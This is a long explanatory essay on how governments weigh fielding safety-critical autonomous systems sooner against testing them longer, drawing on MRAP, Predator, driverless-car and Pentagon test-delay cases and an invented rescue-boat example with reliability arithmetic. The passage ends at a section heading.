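# Fielding sooner or testing longer: how governments decide when a safety-critical autonomous system is ready for use

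## The choice between fielding sooner and testing longer

Governments buy boats, aircraft and weapons that choose their own actions for part of a mission, and some of these machines can kill people when they go wrong. Before such a machine goes into use, officials must decide whether it is ready. People may die if officials hold back a working machine for more tests when it could have saved them, or if they release one that fails in a way nobody has seen before. Officials often cannot tell which of these mistakes they are about to make, because they have not yet run the tests they would need to find out.

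The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) presents this choice as a hypothetical case. Commanders want an autonomous system for a coming combat operation. Nobody has tested it in some of the conditions they expect, and it has behaved several times in ways its designers did not intend. Sending it at once could still save lives. The guidebook asks whether the commanders can ethically use it, and answers only that the responsible decision may be unclear. It could hardly say more, since the case contains no figures for how many lives would be lost by waiting, how often the untested conditions would come up, or how bad the unintended behaviour was.

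### The two arguments

People who want to field a system sooner, meaning put it into real operational use, point to the harm that can occur while testing continues. Swimmers can drown while a better rescue boat is still in trials, so they compare an imperfect boat with what crews have now, and it may well be better. In war, the enemy also changes his equipment during the trials, and a test programme that takes years can approve a weapon against a threat that no longer exists. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in September 2026 that war was changing faster than the process that supports it, and cited Ukraine as the lesson, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reported that a spokesperson for the American counter-drone task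 force also complained of slow bureaucracy and fast-moving threats. Real use also teaches lessons that trials miss. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the preparations for a new autonomous warfare command, wrote in October 2026 that the Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut, in a letter described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. A year earlier, Hegseth had said in a speech quoted by Military Times (2026), "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," meaning that he would accept more disappointing purchases so that fewer troops go without equipment.

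People who want to test longer reply that someone will find the faults eventually, and that it should be a test crew. The Department of Defense guidebook explains that safety is hard to demonstrate because it means showing that hazards are absent, and an autonomous machine no longer has a human operator to catch what its designers missed. Copies of the machine usually run the same software, so a whole fleet can share one fault. Fielding sooner may not save time, either. In August 2026 War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* argued that operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. The commentary mostly concerns generative AI, which the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for using within 30 days of release, but a boat crew who have watched their boat turn the wrong way would probably do the same. The Pentagon's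 Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports on weapons independently of those who buy them, has also lost staff. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, concluded that the cuts raise the chance of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. As Military Times notes, the auditors found no confirmed case of a weapon that arrived with a hidden fault.

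Both sides want testing, and Hegseth's plan uses realistic exercises and, when possible, combat to try out autonomous systems. They disagree largely about where the first serious failures should happen and who will be nearby. Combat is more realistic than any test range, but it is a poor place to learn why a system failed, since the wreck may be at the bottom of the sea and several things may have gone wrong at once. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how many lives would be lost to delay and how likely it is that untested conditions hide a serious fault. These facts differ from one system to the next, so an official who cares only about saving lives could reasonably field one system early and keep testing another.

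### Basic terms

A safety-critical autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions for some period and can kill or injure people if it fails. Remote-controlled machines do not count, however dangerous they are. Ukraine's sea drones are mostly remote-controlled, while the US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command, according to a Reuters report carried by TRT World after two of the Navy's test boats collided off California in 2025. Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, which may do it with artificial intelligence or, in some cases, with hand-written rules alone.

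Safety-critical autonomous systems have both civil and military uses. A coast guard may want autonomous rescue or patrol boats, and a fire service may want pilotless aircraft that drop water. Armies buy drones and air defences to shoot down hostile ones. Approval times are a current concern for air defence. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that in November 2026 Hegseth issued a corrected memo meant to reform the long approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

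The Pentagon has a narrower definition for weapons. Its 2023 directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The distinction therefore depends on whether the operator or the weapon judges the target, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out. Its example of an autonomous weapon is the V2U, a Russian munition that can reportedly find and attack targets even without a radio link. The directive's wording may change, because President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The directive does not cover a rescue boat, which engages no targets, but the Department of Defense guidebook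 recommends the directive's testing principles for all autonomous systems.

A failure mode is a particular way in which a system goes wrong, with its cause and its effect. For example, spray covers a boat's camera, the software classifies the white image as an obstacle, and the boat stops side-on to the waves. An engineer can do more with this description than with "the boat stopped", which gives only the effect.

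Developmental tests take place while engineers are still building a system. Engineers run most of them, to find faults and check the system against its specification. In an operational test, ordinary users try the system in conditions meant to match real use. For weapons, the US statute published on govinfo calls for a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09*, requires realistic tests of both kinds so that commanders can be confident the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts.

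Benign conditions are test conditions easier than those of use, such as calm water, clear air and no interference. It makes sense to begin with them because early trials should not endanger anyone, and engineers find the causes of problems more easily when they change one thing at a time. The results mislead when officials treat them as a description of the whole job. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, one risk of poor test coverage is that people who test only in ideal conditions overestimate what the system can do.

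### Why autonomy makes testing harder

Engineers who have tested a winch at light load and at full load can work out with some confidence how it will perform at half load, because it does the same thing each time. A 2012 briefing in the archive of NDIA, the American defence industry's association, distinguishes automated machines, which make prescribed decisions in conditions that people understand and can predict, from autonomous machines, which make adaptive decisions in conditions that people cannot predict.

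An autonomous machine responds to what it senses, a process Pentagon testers divide into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. On a rescue boat, cameras and radar collect data about the scene. Software compares the data with its model of the world and labels the objects in view. A planning program picks a course, and the engine and rudder move the boat along it. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that noise, delay or poor calibration at one step can grow into a larger problem at later steps.

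When waves hide a swimmer for a few seconds at a time, an autonomous boat's software might register that one swimmer as several separate objects, and its planning program might then switch course back and forth between them. This can happen even though no part has broken and each program has done roughly what its designers wrote. A calm-water trial would never reveal this behaviour, because the swimmer would stay in view. Worse conditions mostly make a winch perform worse, but they can also make an autonomous boat behave in ways its testers have never seen.

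A helmsman would notice that something was wrong and slow down, so testers of crewed boats can leave much of that adjusting to him. Without a helmsman, they must also test whether the boat adjusts itself in each condition where it may need to.

The Department of Defense guidebook estimates that a system could easily meet billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. The conditions it lists include weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and the number of friendly units nearby, each with many factors of its own. For example, ten factors with ten settings each make ten billion combinations, and a crew testing one a minute without a break would need about 19,000 years to test them all.

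Machine learning, in which engineers train software on examples instead of writing its rules, makes this problem worse. Testers can use physics to predict how a winch will behave in conditions between those they tested. A learned component may have no such underlying model, so a good result in one condition can be weak evidence about a slightly different one. A few systems may also keep learning after fielding, in which case test results describe the system only as it was when tested. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. Testers would have to notice the change, which might be barely visible, and then work out how it would affect missions over other brown ground.

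The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the Pentagon, concludes that the normal sequence of tests cannot cover every decision an autonomous system could face. In another document, IDA calls it impossible to test even a representative sample of the combinations. That seems right about the inner workings of the software, but tests can still measure overall reliability. A coast guard testing an autonomous boat can estimate how often it fails overall, however many combinations exist, by picking trial missions at random from the kinds it really runs. It learns much less about a rare condition that the trials happened to miss, and least about one that the test crew deliberately avoided, such as a storm. These gaps matter because users need more than a good average. Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy*, treat trust in the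 system's decisions, across all the situations and environments it may meet, as a fundamental challenge.

### The rescue-boat example

Suppose a coast guard has bought an autonomous rescue boat and must decide whether to field it. The case and its numbers are invented. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy, and they stay the same in every calculation.

| | Calm seas | Heavy seas |
|---|---|---|
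| Missions a year | 800 | 200 |
| Extra lives saved per mission, before counting failures | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Chance of failure per mission | 0.002 | 0.02 if the boat is sound, 0.30 if it is fragile |
| Lives lost per failure | 1 | 1 |

The boat would go out 1,000 times a year, with a mix of conditions of 80 per cent calm seas and 20 per cent heavy seas. "Extra lives" are those the boat would save beyond what the coast guard's present crews and equipment would save. It would save one extra life in every 50 missions in calm seas and one in every ten in heavy seas, where the present crews do worst.

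Nobody yet knows how the boat behaves in heavy seas. A sound design would fail there in one mission out of 50, and a fragile one in three out of ten. Officials put the chance that the design is fragile at 30 per cent. That figure expresses their uncertainty about which design they have bought, so a good test could raise or lower it without any change to the boat. The 0.30 in the table is a different quantity, the rate at which a fragile boat would fail in heavy seas.

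In calm seas the boat saves ten people for each one it kills (0.02 lives saved per mission against 0.002 lost). In heavy seas the ratio depends on whether the boat is sound or fragile. A sound boat saves five people for each one it kills (0.10 saved against 0.02 lost), while a fragile boat kills three for each one it saves (0.30 lost against 0.10 saved).

In a real case, one failure might kill no one and another might kill several people, the true failure rate could lie anywhere between the two values, and there would be more than two sea states. A real coast guard would also have to justify its starting figure of 30 per cent, perhaps from the record of similar hulls and software. Officials who started from 10 or 60 per cent might reach a different decision about the same boat.

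## Estimating the lives a delay would cost

To estimate how many lives a delay would cost, officials multiply four quantities:

*lives lost to delay = deaths per year now × share of those deaths the system would prevent × share of cases the fielded units could reach × years of delay*

The share prevented is net of any deaths the system would cause. It should compare the system with whatever crews would use in the meantime, which may be better than what they have today. Officials easily forget about reach. A boat stationed on one stretch of coast cannot help people elsewhere, and a drone is no use while it sits in a warehouse without a battery. The years of delay should include only the extra wait that testing adds. If the factory could not have delivered for another three months anyway, those months do not count.

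### The estimate for the rescue boat

The figures for the rescue boat count extra lives saved per mission, so they already combine present deaths with the share of those deaths prevented. In a year the boat would save 16 extra people in calm seas (800 missions × 0.02) and 20 in heavy seas (200 × 0.10). Its failures would kill 1.6 people in calm seas (800 × 0.002). In heavy seas they would kill 4 people if the boat is sound (200 × 0.02) and 60 if it is fragile (200 × 0.30).

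| Net lives saved | If the boat is sound | If the boat is fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Calm seas, one year | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Heavy seas, one year | 16.0 | −40.0 |
| All missions, one year | 30.4 | −25.6 |
| All missions, six months | 15.2 | −12.8 |

A six-month delay therefore leads to 15.2 more deaths if the boat is sound and 12.8 fewer if it is fragile. Both figures assume that the boat is available for every mission and that conditions over the six months are as mixed as usual. If a shortage of spare parts kept the boat in harbour for half the period, the figures would fall to 7.6 and 6.4. If the season were calm for all 500 missions, the delay would lead to 9 more deaths whichever design the coast guard had bought.

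An official who warns that six months of testing will lead to 15 more deaths is assuming that the boat is sound. The coast guard wants to test the boat in heavy seas because it does not yet know that, so the official is arguing against the test by assuming the boat would pass. Anyone who claims that waiting will save 12.8 lives makes the same mistake by assuming that the boat is fragile.

Officials can average over the two designs instead. With a 30 per cent chance that the boat is fragile, the delay causes an average of 6.8 additional deaths (0.7 × 15.2 − 0.3 × 12.8). This is better than assuming one design, but the answer depends on the 30 per cent, which no test has confirmed either. An official who started from 10 per cent would estimate 12.4 additional deaths, and one who started from 60 per cent would estimate that the delay prevents 1.6. The average also leaves out whatever the coast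 guard would learn by waiting, which is the reason to wait.

The other inputs are easier to estimate. Rescue logs record how many people die now and in what seas, and the builder knows roughly when boats will be ready. Officials can avoid overstating what they know by reporting the disputed part of the estimate separately. For this boat, six months of calm-sea missions would save an estimated 7.2 lives under either design. Heavy-sea missions would either raise that figure by 8 or lower it by 20, and nobody can tell which without evidence from heavy seas.

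### Armoured trucks in Iraq

The best-documented case of a government choosing speed does not involve an autonomous system. From 2007 the Pentagon rushed mine-resistant, ambush-protected trucks (MRAPs) to Iraq, where roadside bombs were killing troops in lighter vehicles. The programme eventually produced 27,000 trucks for $45 billion, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math*.

Ashton Carter, a senior Pentagon official, told USA Today that troops in an MRAP truck were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in a Humvee, the Army's standard light vehicle (Breaking Defense, 2012). The Pentagon's programme office credited MRAPs with saving 40,000 lives. Diplomatic Courier gives casualty rates (killed and injured) of 6 per cent for troops in MRAPs, 22 per cent for troops in armoured Humvees and 15 per cent for troops in Abrams tanks. These rates may partly reflect where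 crews took each vehicle and what attacks they faced, as well as how well it protected them.

In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, the economists Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011) used Army records on 424 units over 71 months to try to separate the effect of the trucks from the effect of the fighting around them. As a condition of release, the Pentagon required them to disguise the names of the theatre and the vehicles, but the descriptions fit Iraq and three generations of truck: light ones at about $50,000 each, medium ones with more armour at $170,000, and MRAPs at $600,000.

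The researchers estimated how a unit's deaths in a month changed with the number of trucks of each type it held. Simply comparing units that had many MRAPs with units that had few could have been misleading, because the Army may have sent its best trucks to the most dangerous places. They therefore ran seven versions of the estimate with different adjustments. Some compared units in the same province in the same month, others compared each unit with its own record at other times, and the most demanding did both.

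For infantry, replacing 100 light trucks with medium ones prevented between 0.04 and 0.43 deaths a month, depending on the version of the analysis. Replacing medium trucks with MRAPs made almost no further difference. The economists valued a life at $7.5 million, a common figure in American cost-benefit analysis. At that value, 100 MRAPs had to prevent at least 0.16 more deaths a month than 100 medium trucks to justify their extra cost, and on average across the seven versions they prevented slightly fewer. The estimates are imprecise and are consistent with either a modest benefit from the MRAP or none.

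The two economists took their findings to *Foreign Affairs*, where they wrote that the Army had saved one infantry life for every seven medium vehicles it bought, and that MRAPs had saved no more lives than medium vehicles. Inside Defense's *MRAP Money* reports that the programme office reacted sharply. According to Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012), Franz Gayl, a Marine Corps science adviser who had pressed for MRAPs, objected that the economists had judged a programme for all four services in two wars on a narrow set of data. His objection is fair, because the study covers about a fifth of the Army's battalions in one theatre. Gayl also wanted investigators to work through casualties attack by attack.

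A count of that kind would measure how well each truck protected the people inside it, but not how troops changed what they did once they had the truck. Rohlfs and Sullivan found that armoured and cavalry units with new trucks made less use of their even heavier tracked vehicles, and concluded that this raised deaths in those units. Carter's claim and the economists' finding can therefore both be true. An MRAP may protect its passengers far better in an explosion while the Army's total deaths barely change, because explosions had become rarer, troops had given up even safer vehicles, or the medium truck already gave most of the protection.

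The figure of 40,000 lives is much harder to defend. In the theatre the economists studied, the Army lost an average of 34 soldiers a month from all causes, or about 2,400 over the 71 months. It had no MRAPs there for more than half of that time. The official figure also covers Afghanistan and the other services, but MRAPs would have to have prevented an enormous number of deaths among them for the total to reach 40,000.

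Timing was the main reason the measured benefit was smaller. Army casualties peaked in month 38 of the records. The first MRAPs arrived about four months later, but only 423 were there by month 45, and the number peaked at 8,500 in month 61. By then the fighting was far less intense. The average medium truck served in a unit that had 0.44 days a month with a death or combat injury, compared with 0.10 for the average MRAP's unit. When Rohlfs and Sullivan adjusted roughly for this by multiplying the MRAP's effect by four, its extra cost came to between $1.4 million and $4.1 million per infantry life saved, well below their limit. That result would reverse their verdict, though they call the evidence only "very suggestive".

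Someone estimating in month 38 how many deaths a delay would cause would probably have multiplied the worst casualties of the war by the full number of trucks on order. Only a small fraction of those trucks arrived over the next few months, and by then the war was calmer. Both assumptions would have made the estimate too high, even if every claim about the V-shaped hull was correct. But the same figures suggest that starting earlier, when bombs were killing more people, could have saved many lives.

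### The Predator drone

The Air Force used the Predator, a reconnaissance drone, before, during and after a test that the drone failed. A crew on the ground flew it, so it was not autonomous, but the Pentagon faced the same choice between fielding a useful machine and waiting for a better one. The Air Force had deployed early Predators almost continuously since a demonstration programme ended in 1996. Its own testers ran the formal operational test in Nevada in October 2000.

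The Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), then reviewed the results. Its *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) found the Predator "not operationally effective or suitable" as tested. The aircraft's errors in locating targets were about twice what the requirement allowed. The Air Force wanted a Predator over the target 75 per cent of the time at a range of 400 nautical miles. The test data suggested 60 per cent at best, using a handover procedure so confusing that the local commander soon banned it. Bad weather, which grounded the aircraft three times, and a lost day on the range cut flying to nearly half of what was planned.

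The Air Force's testers saw the same faults but still called the Predator effective, with limitations. Inside Defense's *Predator UAV Given Poor Review by Pentagon Testers* reported that American forces were already using the drone in Afghanistan when the poor verdict became public. By 2002 the programme had lost about 20 Predators. An Air Force official told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *The Little Predator That Could*, that most went down over enemy territory.

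DOT&E said the Predator later succeeded because commanders in the field gave it only jobs within its known limits and crews had found awkward ways around many of its faults. One workaround, according to AccessWDUN, was to keep the drone on the ground unless the weather was perfect. Some people take the Predator's success as proof that the testers were wrong, but the testers had judged it against everything the Air Force had asked for, including search and rescue and continuous watch over a battlefield.

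The Predator's record therefore supports early use within limits, but it gives little support to skipping the test, because crews needed to know the limits to stay within them. It also implies that officials estimating the lives lost to a delay should count only the missions on which users would actually send the system. For example, a coast guard that planned to keep its new boat in harbour during storms could not count lives the boat would save in storms. None of the published assessments estimates how many lives the Predator saved, so its record provides no figure to use in such an estimate.

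### Driverless cars

In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the American road-safety agency, noted that 35,200 people had died on US roads the year before and asked how many more would die while the country waited for perfect driverless cars. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, from the American research organisation RAND, quotes his question, which two RAND researchers set out to answer.

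Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, modelled road deaths over time under different rules for release. The most permissive rule allowed companies to sell driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, while the stricter rules required them to be 75 or 90 per cent safer. Since nobody knew how quickly people would adopt the cars or how quickly the technology would improve, the researchers compared 500 scenarios (RAND, *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*).

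Over 15 years, the permissive rule saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the conditions Kalra and Groves explored, and over 30 years it saved more in all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reported that the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives. In some cases, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the conditions most favorable to waiting, the long-term death toll was about equal to that of early release.

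The first cars sold contribute little to these totals. If cars 10 per cent safer than human drivers did all the driving in the United States, they would prevent about 3,500 of the 35,200 deaths a year. If they did 1 per cent of the driving, they would prevent about 35. The totals reach hundreds of thousands only if the cars spread and also become much safer, and do so earlier than they would have under a stricter rule. According to RAND, putting the cars on the road sooner allows them to improve more quickly.

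Much of the argument depends on that assumption, which is open to challenge. If engineers could learn nearly as much from closed tracks, simulation and cars with a human supervisor, waiting would lead to far fewer deaths. A run of early deaths might also turn the public against the cars and slow their spread. And the permissive rule applies only to a car that is already 10 per cent safer than a human driver, which somebody must establish before anyone sells it. If the car is instead 10 per cent more dangerous, releasing it would cause additional deaths in the first years.

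Crash records from driverless taxis since 2017 cannot show how the permissive rule would have turned out, because companies have introduced the taxis city by city and within set areas rather than selling a slightly safer car to everyone.

The case for learning from systems already in use is also weaker for most government systems than for cars. Engineers could learn from an enormous amount of driving by a national fleet of cars. The rescue boat would meet heavy seas only 200 times a year, and a fragile boat used every time would kill about 60 people. The coast guard would discover the fault long before the year ended, but it could instead discover it in trials with nobody in the water.

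### Whether testing causes the delay

All these estimates assume that testing causes the delay. Michael Gilmore, who led the test office in the early 2010s, disputed that and had his staff review late programmes to find out what had delayed them.

In April 2011 DOT&E (2011) presented case studies of 41 major programmes, each at least a year late in reaching a major milestone. Developmental tests had found performance problems in two-thirds of them, and more than half of those also had problems in operational tests. An independent team that reviewed 40 late programmes the same year found that testing had contributed to delay in seven and was the principal cause in none, according to ExecutiveGov. Gilmore and Ashton Carter, who then ran the Pentagon's weapons buying, both signed the memo reporting this result (Military Periscope, 2011). Carter's signature makes the finding more credible, because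 the people who buy weapons have more reason than the testers to blame tests for a late programme.

In the largest review, DOT&E (2014) examined 115 programmes with delays of between six months and 15 years. It argued that delays are usually caused by faults in the system that testing reveals, and called it a common misperception that testing itself causes them. The most common reason for delay was a performance problem found in developmental or operational tests. Problems in conducting the tests were the least common reason, contributing in 26 of the 115 cases (23 per cent), and DOT&E never found them to be the only reason.

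A later update, DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), lists the reasons programme by programme. It attributes a delay of at least 17 years in the decision to build the Patriot PAC-3 missile at full rate to management problems and faults found in operational tests. It lists a 10-year delay in transferring THAAD, another missile defence system, to the Army. In that case the causes did include problems conducting tests, along with manufacturing and management problems and faults found in both kinds of test.

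These counts cover only the reasons programmes missed their schedules, and a schedule already includes time for testing. If a programme plans a two-year test campaign and finishes it on time, the reviewers record no delay, though its users have waited two years. An official deciding whether to add or remove a test needs to count those two years. The reviewers also selected only programmes that had run late, so their counts cannot show how often testing goes smoothly. The test office did all the reviews except the independent team's, so it was assessing complaints about itself.

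A deeper disagreement is over what to do after a test finds a fault. The test office blames the delay on the fault. Someone who wants to field sooner could accept this and still argue that troops should get the system now and the repair later, as they did with the Predator. Whether that is sensible depends on the fault. Fielding a boat that occasionally loses its radio is easier to justify than fielding one that turns side-on to the waves.

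The Government Accountability Office (GAO) noted that programme managers and the test office have different incentives, which can lead them to disagree over how much operational testing a system needs. *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits*, by POGO, a watchdog group that favours independent testing, reports that the worst disputes could add costs through more testing, production delays and refitting units already built. But military officials told GAO that they usually settled such differences in reasonable time, and they could name only a limited number of significant disputes. According to POGO, managers resisted most when the test office wanted tests closer to real combat.

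Thomas Christie, who led the test office at the time of the Predator report, wrote in DOT&E's annual report that "testing takes too much time" was often an excuse for cutting tests, but also that tests could go faster. He blamed part of the problem on funding. Each programme had to pay part of the test ranges' overhead as well as the cost of its own tests, so managers ordered fewer tests, which raised the price of the rest. After the attacks of September 2001, his office began looking for systems that it could test more quickly, and for some that it already knew enough about to say they would help troops as they were. A government that spends more on ranges and test crews can therefore shorten the wait without giving up any evidence, but people overlook this option when they argue only about whether to test.

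Production problems can delay testing. In July 2026 GAO reported that the second battery of the Army's Dark Eagle hypersonic missile would arrive in fiscal 2028 instead of late fiscal 2027. This was partly because production problems had delayed tests of a new variant, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). An official who knew only that the Army was awaiting test results might have blamed the testers.

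Production can also hold up a system after its trials are over. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program held a competition for small attack drones that ended in March 2026, and ordered 22,320 drones from the eleven leading companies. It wanted half within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. Roblin (2026) reports in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that more than five months later the companies had delivered 13,440, or 60 per cent, and only three had filled their orders. He thought the likely cause was a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that comply with the American ban on Chinese components. Inspections may have added to the wait, since the programme's tracker listed the drones from three companies as delivered but pending inspection. Roblin could not tell whether inspectors had found faults or the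 paperwork was slow.

While parts are short, the companies can often keep testing with few or no additional deaths, because the drones would not have reached anyone sooner. Similarly, suppose the coast guard could run its six months of rescue boat trials with a prototype, and an engine shortage would have kept the boat out of service for the first four months anyway. The trials would then delay the boat by only two months. If the boat is sound, that delay would lead to about 5 deaths instead of 15.2, and if it is fragile, the delay would prevent about 4 deaths instead of 12.8.

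## Working out what a test result proves

Suppose the coast guard sends its rescue boat on 300 trial missions in calm seas, and the boat completes every one. A boat that fails on one calm-sea mission in 500, the rate in the invented example, would still complete all 300 trials 55 per cent of the time. Officials therefore cannot conclude from a perfect record that the boat never fails, but they can work out how often it might fail and still have produced that record.

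### How many trials it takes

If a boat fails in a proportion *p* of its missions, it has a probability of 1 − *p* of completing any one of them. Its chance of completing *n* missions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided that no mission affects the next. A boat with a high failure rate is unlikely to produce a long run of successes, so a long run is evidence against high rates. By convention, testers rule out every rate at which a perfect run would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives the number of failure-free trials they need:

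*n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so the number of trials is about 3/*p*. Conversely, after *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 3/*n*. The coast guard's 300 calm trials therefore put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate in calm seas.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed at 95 per cent confidence |
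|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.2 per cent | 1,497 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

A boat must be much more reliable than claimed to have a fair chance of proving the claim through failure-free trials. One that fails in one mission out of 1,000 is well below a 0.2 per cent failure rate, but it would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 1,497 trials without a failure. Testers who expect an occasional failure can plan for it by running more trials. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, which is still a useful result.

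Ninety-five per cent confidence means that if the boat's true failure rate were above 1 per cent, fewer than five in every 100 series of 300 trials would be free of failures. People often misread it as a 95 per cent chance that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. To work out that chance, officials must also use what they knew before the trials, such as their 30 per cent estimate that the design is fragile.

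The confidence level is also a choice. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent takes 459 failure-free trials at 99 per cent confidence but only 69 at 50 per cent. The car industry sometimes uses the 50 per cent level for components, according to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). A builder who advertises "99 per cent reliability" without naming a confidence level could be relying on either number of trials.

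Kalra and Paddock, two RAND researchers, used the same formula to work out how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than traffic on American roads in 2013, which had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95 per cent confidence, a company would have had to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed about 12.5 years. Google's test cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, less than half of 1 per cent of the distance required.

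Measuring the death rate would have taken far longer than showing that it was below a given limit. To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths, and cars as safe as human drivers would travel 8.8 billion miles before causing that many. The same 100 cars would have taken about 400 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

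Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, analyzed real crash data and replied that millions of miles are usually enough. He used a different criterion, based on the "Vision Zero" goal of eliminating road deaths, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Even his method required 1.9 billion miles in Sweden, where fatal crashes are very rare. The arithmetic has not changed, although the fleets of 2016 are out of date now that companies run driverless taxis.

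Testing is still practical for the coast guard because the fault it is worried about is far more common than the event the car companies were looking for. Human drivers cause that event about once in 92 million miles, while the fault might occur in three heavy-sea missions out of ten. The coast guard can look for a fault that common in a few days of rough weather.

The formula also holds only if the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Suppose the coast guard runs its 300 trials in the same harbour over ten days, 30 a day. If the boat's success depends mostly on that day's light and traffic, the evidence is closer to ten independent trials than 300. Ten trials without a failure give an upper bound of 26 per cent on the failure rate. The right bound would be between 1 and 26 per cent, and testers can lower it by spreading the same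 number of trials over more days and places.

### Why the bound holds only for the conditions tested

The 300 calm trials include no missions in heavy seas, so officials cannot use them to rule out any failure rate there, even 100 per cent. How often the boat fails in real use depends on its failure rate in each condition and on how often it meets that condition:

*overall failure rate = sum over all conditions of (share of missions × failure rate)*

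With the example's mix of conditions, a fragile boat would fail on 6.2 per cent of missions (0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.30), or about 62 a year, although its calm trials were perfect. A sound boat would fail on 0.56 per cent (0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.02), or about six a year. Both designs fail equally often in calm seas, so no number of calm trials could distinguish between them.

More trials in calm seas would hardly reduce the overall uncertainty. If officials know nothing about how the system performs in heavy seas, they must allow for an overall failure rate as high as 20.8 per cent after 300 calm trials without a failure (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1), and 20.1 per cent after 3,000.

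Testers who go out in heavy seas can still hide the problem by pooling their results. Suppose one real mission in five takes place in heavy seas, and testers record no failures in 300 calm trials and six failures in 20 heavy-sea trials. The pooled failure rate is six in 320, or 1.9 per cent. Weighting each condition by its share of real missions gives 6 per cent (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.30). The pooled rate is lower because only one trial in 16 took place in heavy seas.

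Officials can estimate the shares from rescue logs, but fielding the boat may change them. Commanders might keep the autonomous boat for the worst nights to avoid risking a crew. If heavy seas made up 40 per cent of its missions, a fragile boat would fail on 12.1 per cent of all its missions. Officials should therefore base the shares on the missions they expect to give the new boat.

### A short test in heavy seas

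A serious fault shows up quickly when testers run the boat under the conditions that expose it. A fragile boat has only a 4 per cent chance of completing nine heavy-sea trials in a row. But if the coast guard rejected any boat that failed even one of the nine trials, it would also reject a sound boat 17 per cent of the time.

Testers can separate the two designs better by running 20 heavy-sea trials and passing any boat that fails at most two. A boat's chance of passing is the sum of its chances of failing exactly zero, one and two times. For a fragile boat, these are 0.08, 0.68 and 2.78 per cent, or 3.5 per cent in total.

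| Failure rate in heavy seas | Chance of passing the 20-trial test |
|---|---|
| 2 per cent (sound boat) | 99.3 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 68 per cent |
| 30 per cent (fragile boat) | 3.5 per cent |

The result would change officials' estimate of whether the design they have bought is fragile. Of 1,000 coast guards in the same position, 300 would have a fragile design and 700 a sound one. About 11 of the fragile designs and 695 of the sound ones would pass the test. A coast guard whose boat passed could therefore lower its estimate that the design is fragile from 30 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. A failure would raise the estimate to about 98 per cent.

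Twenty trials are enough here only because the two designs are so different. In heavy seas, a boat that failed on 10 per cent of missions would kill as many people as it saved, and it would pass this test about two times in three. Even twenty trials without a failure would leave an upper bound of 14 per cent on the failure rate. Officials who think an in-between design is plausible need a longer test. They could rule out a rate of 10 per cent with 29 failure-free trials, but a sound boat would pass that test only 56 per cent of the time, so they would probably want more trials, with a few failures allowed.

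### Why tests drift towards benign conditions

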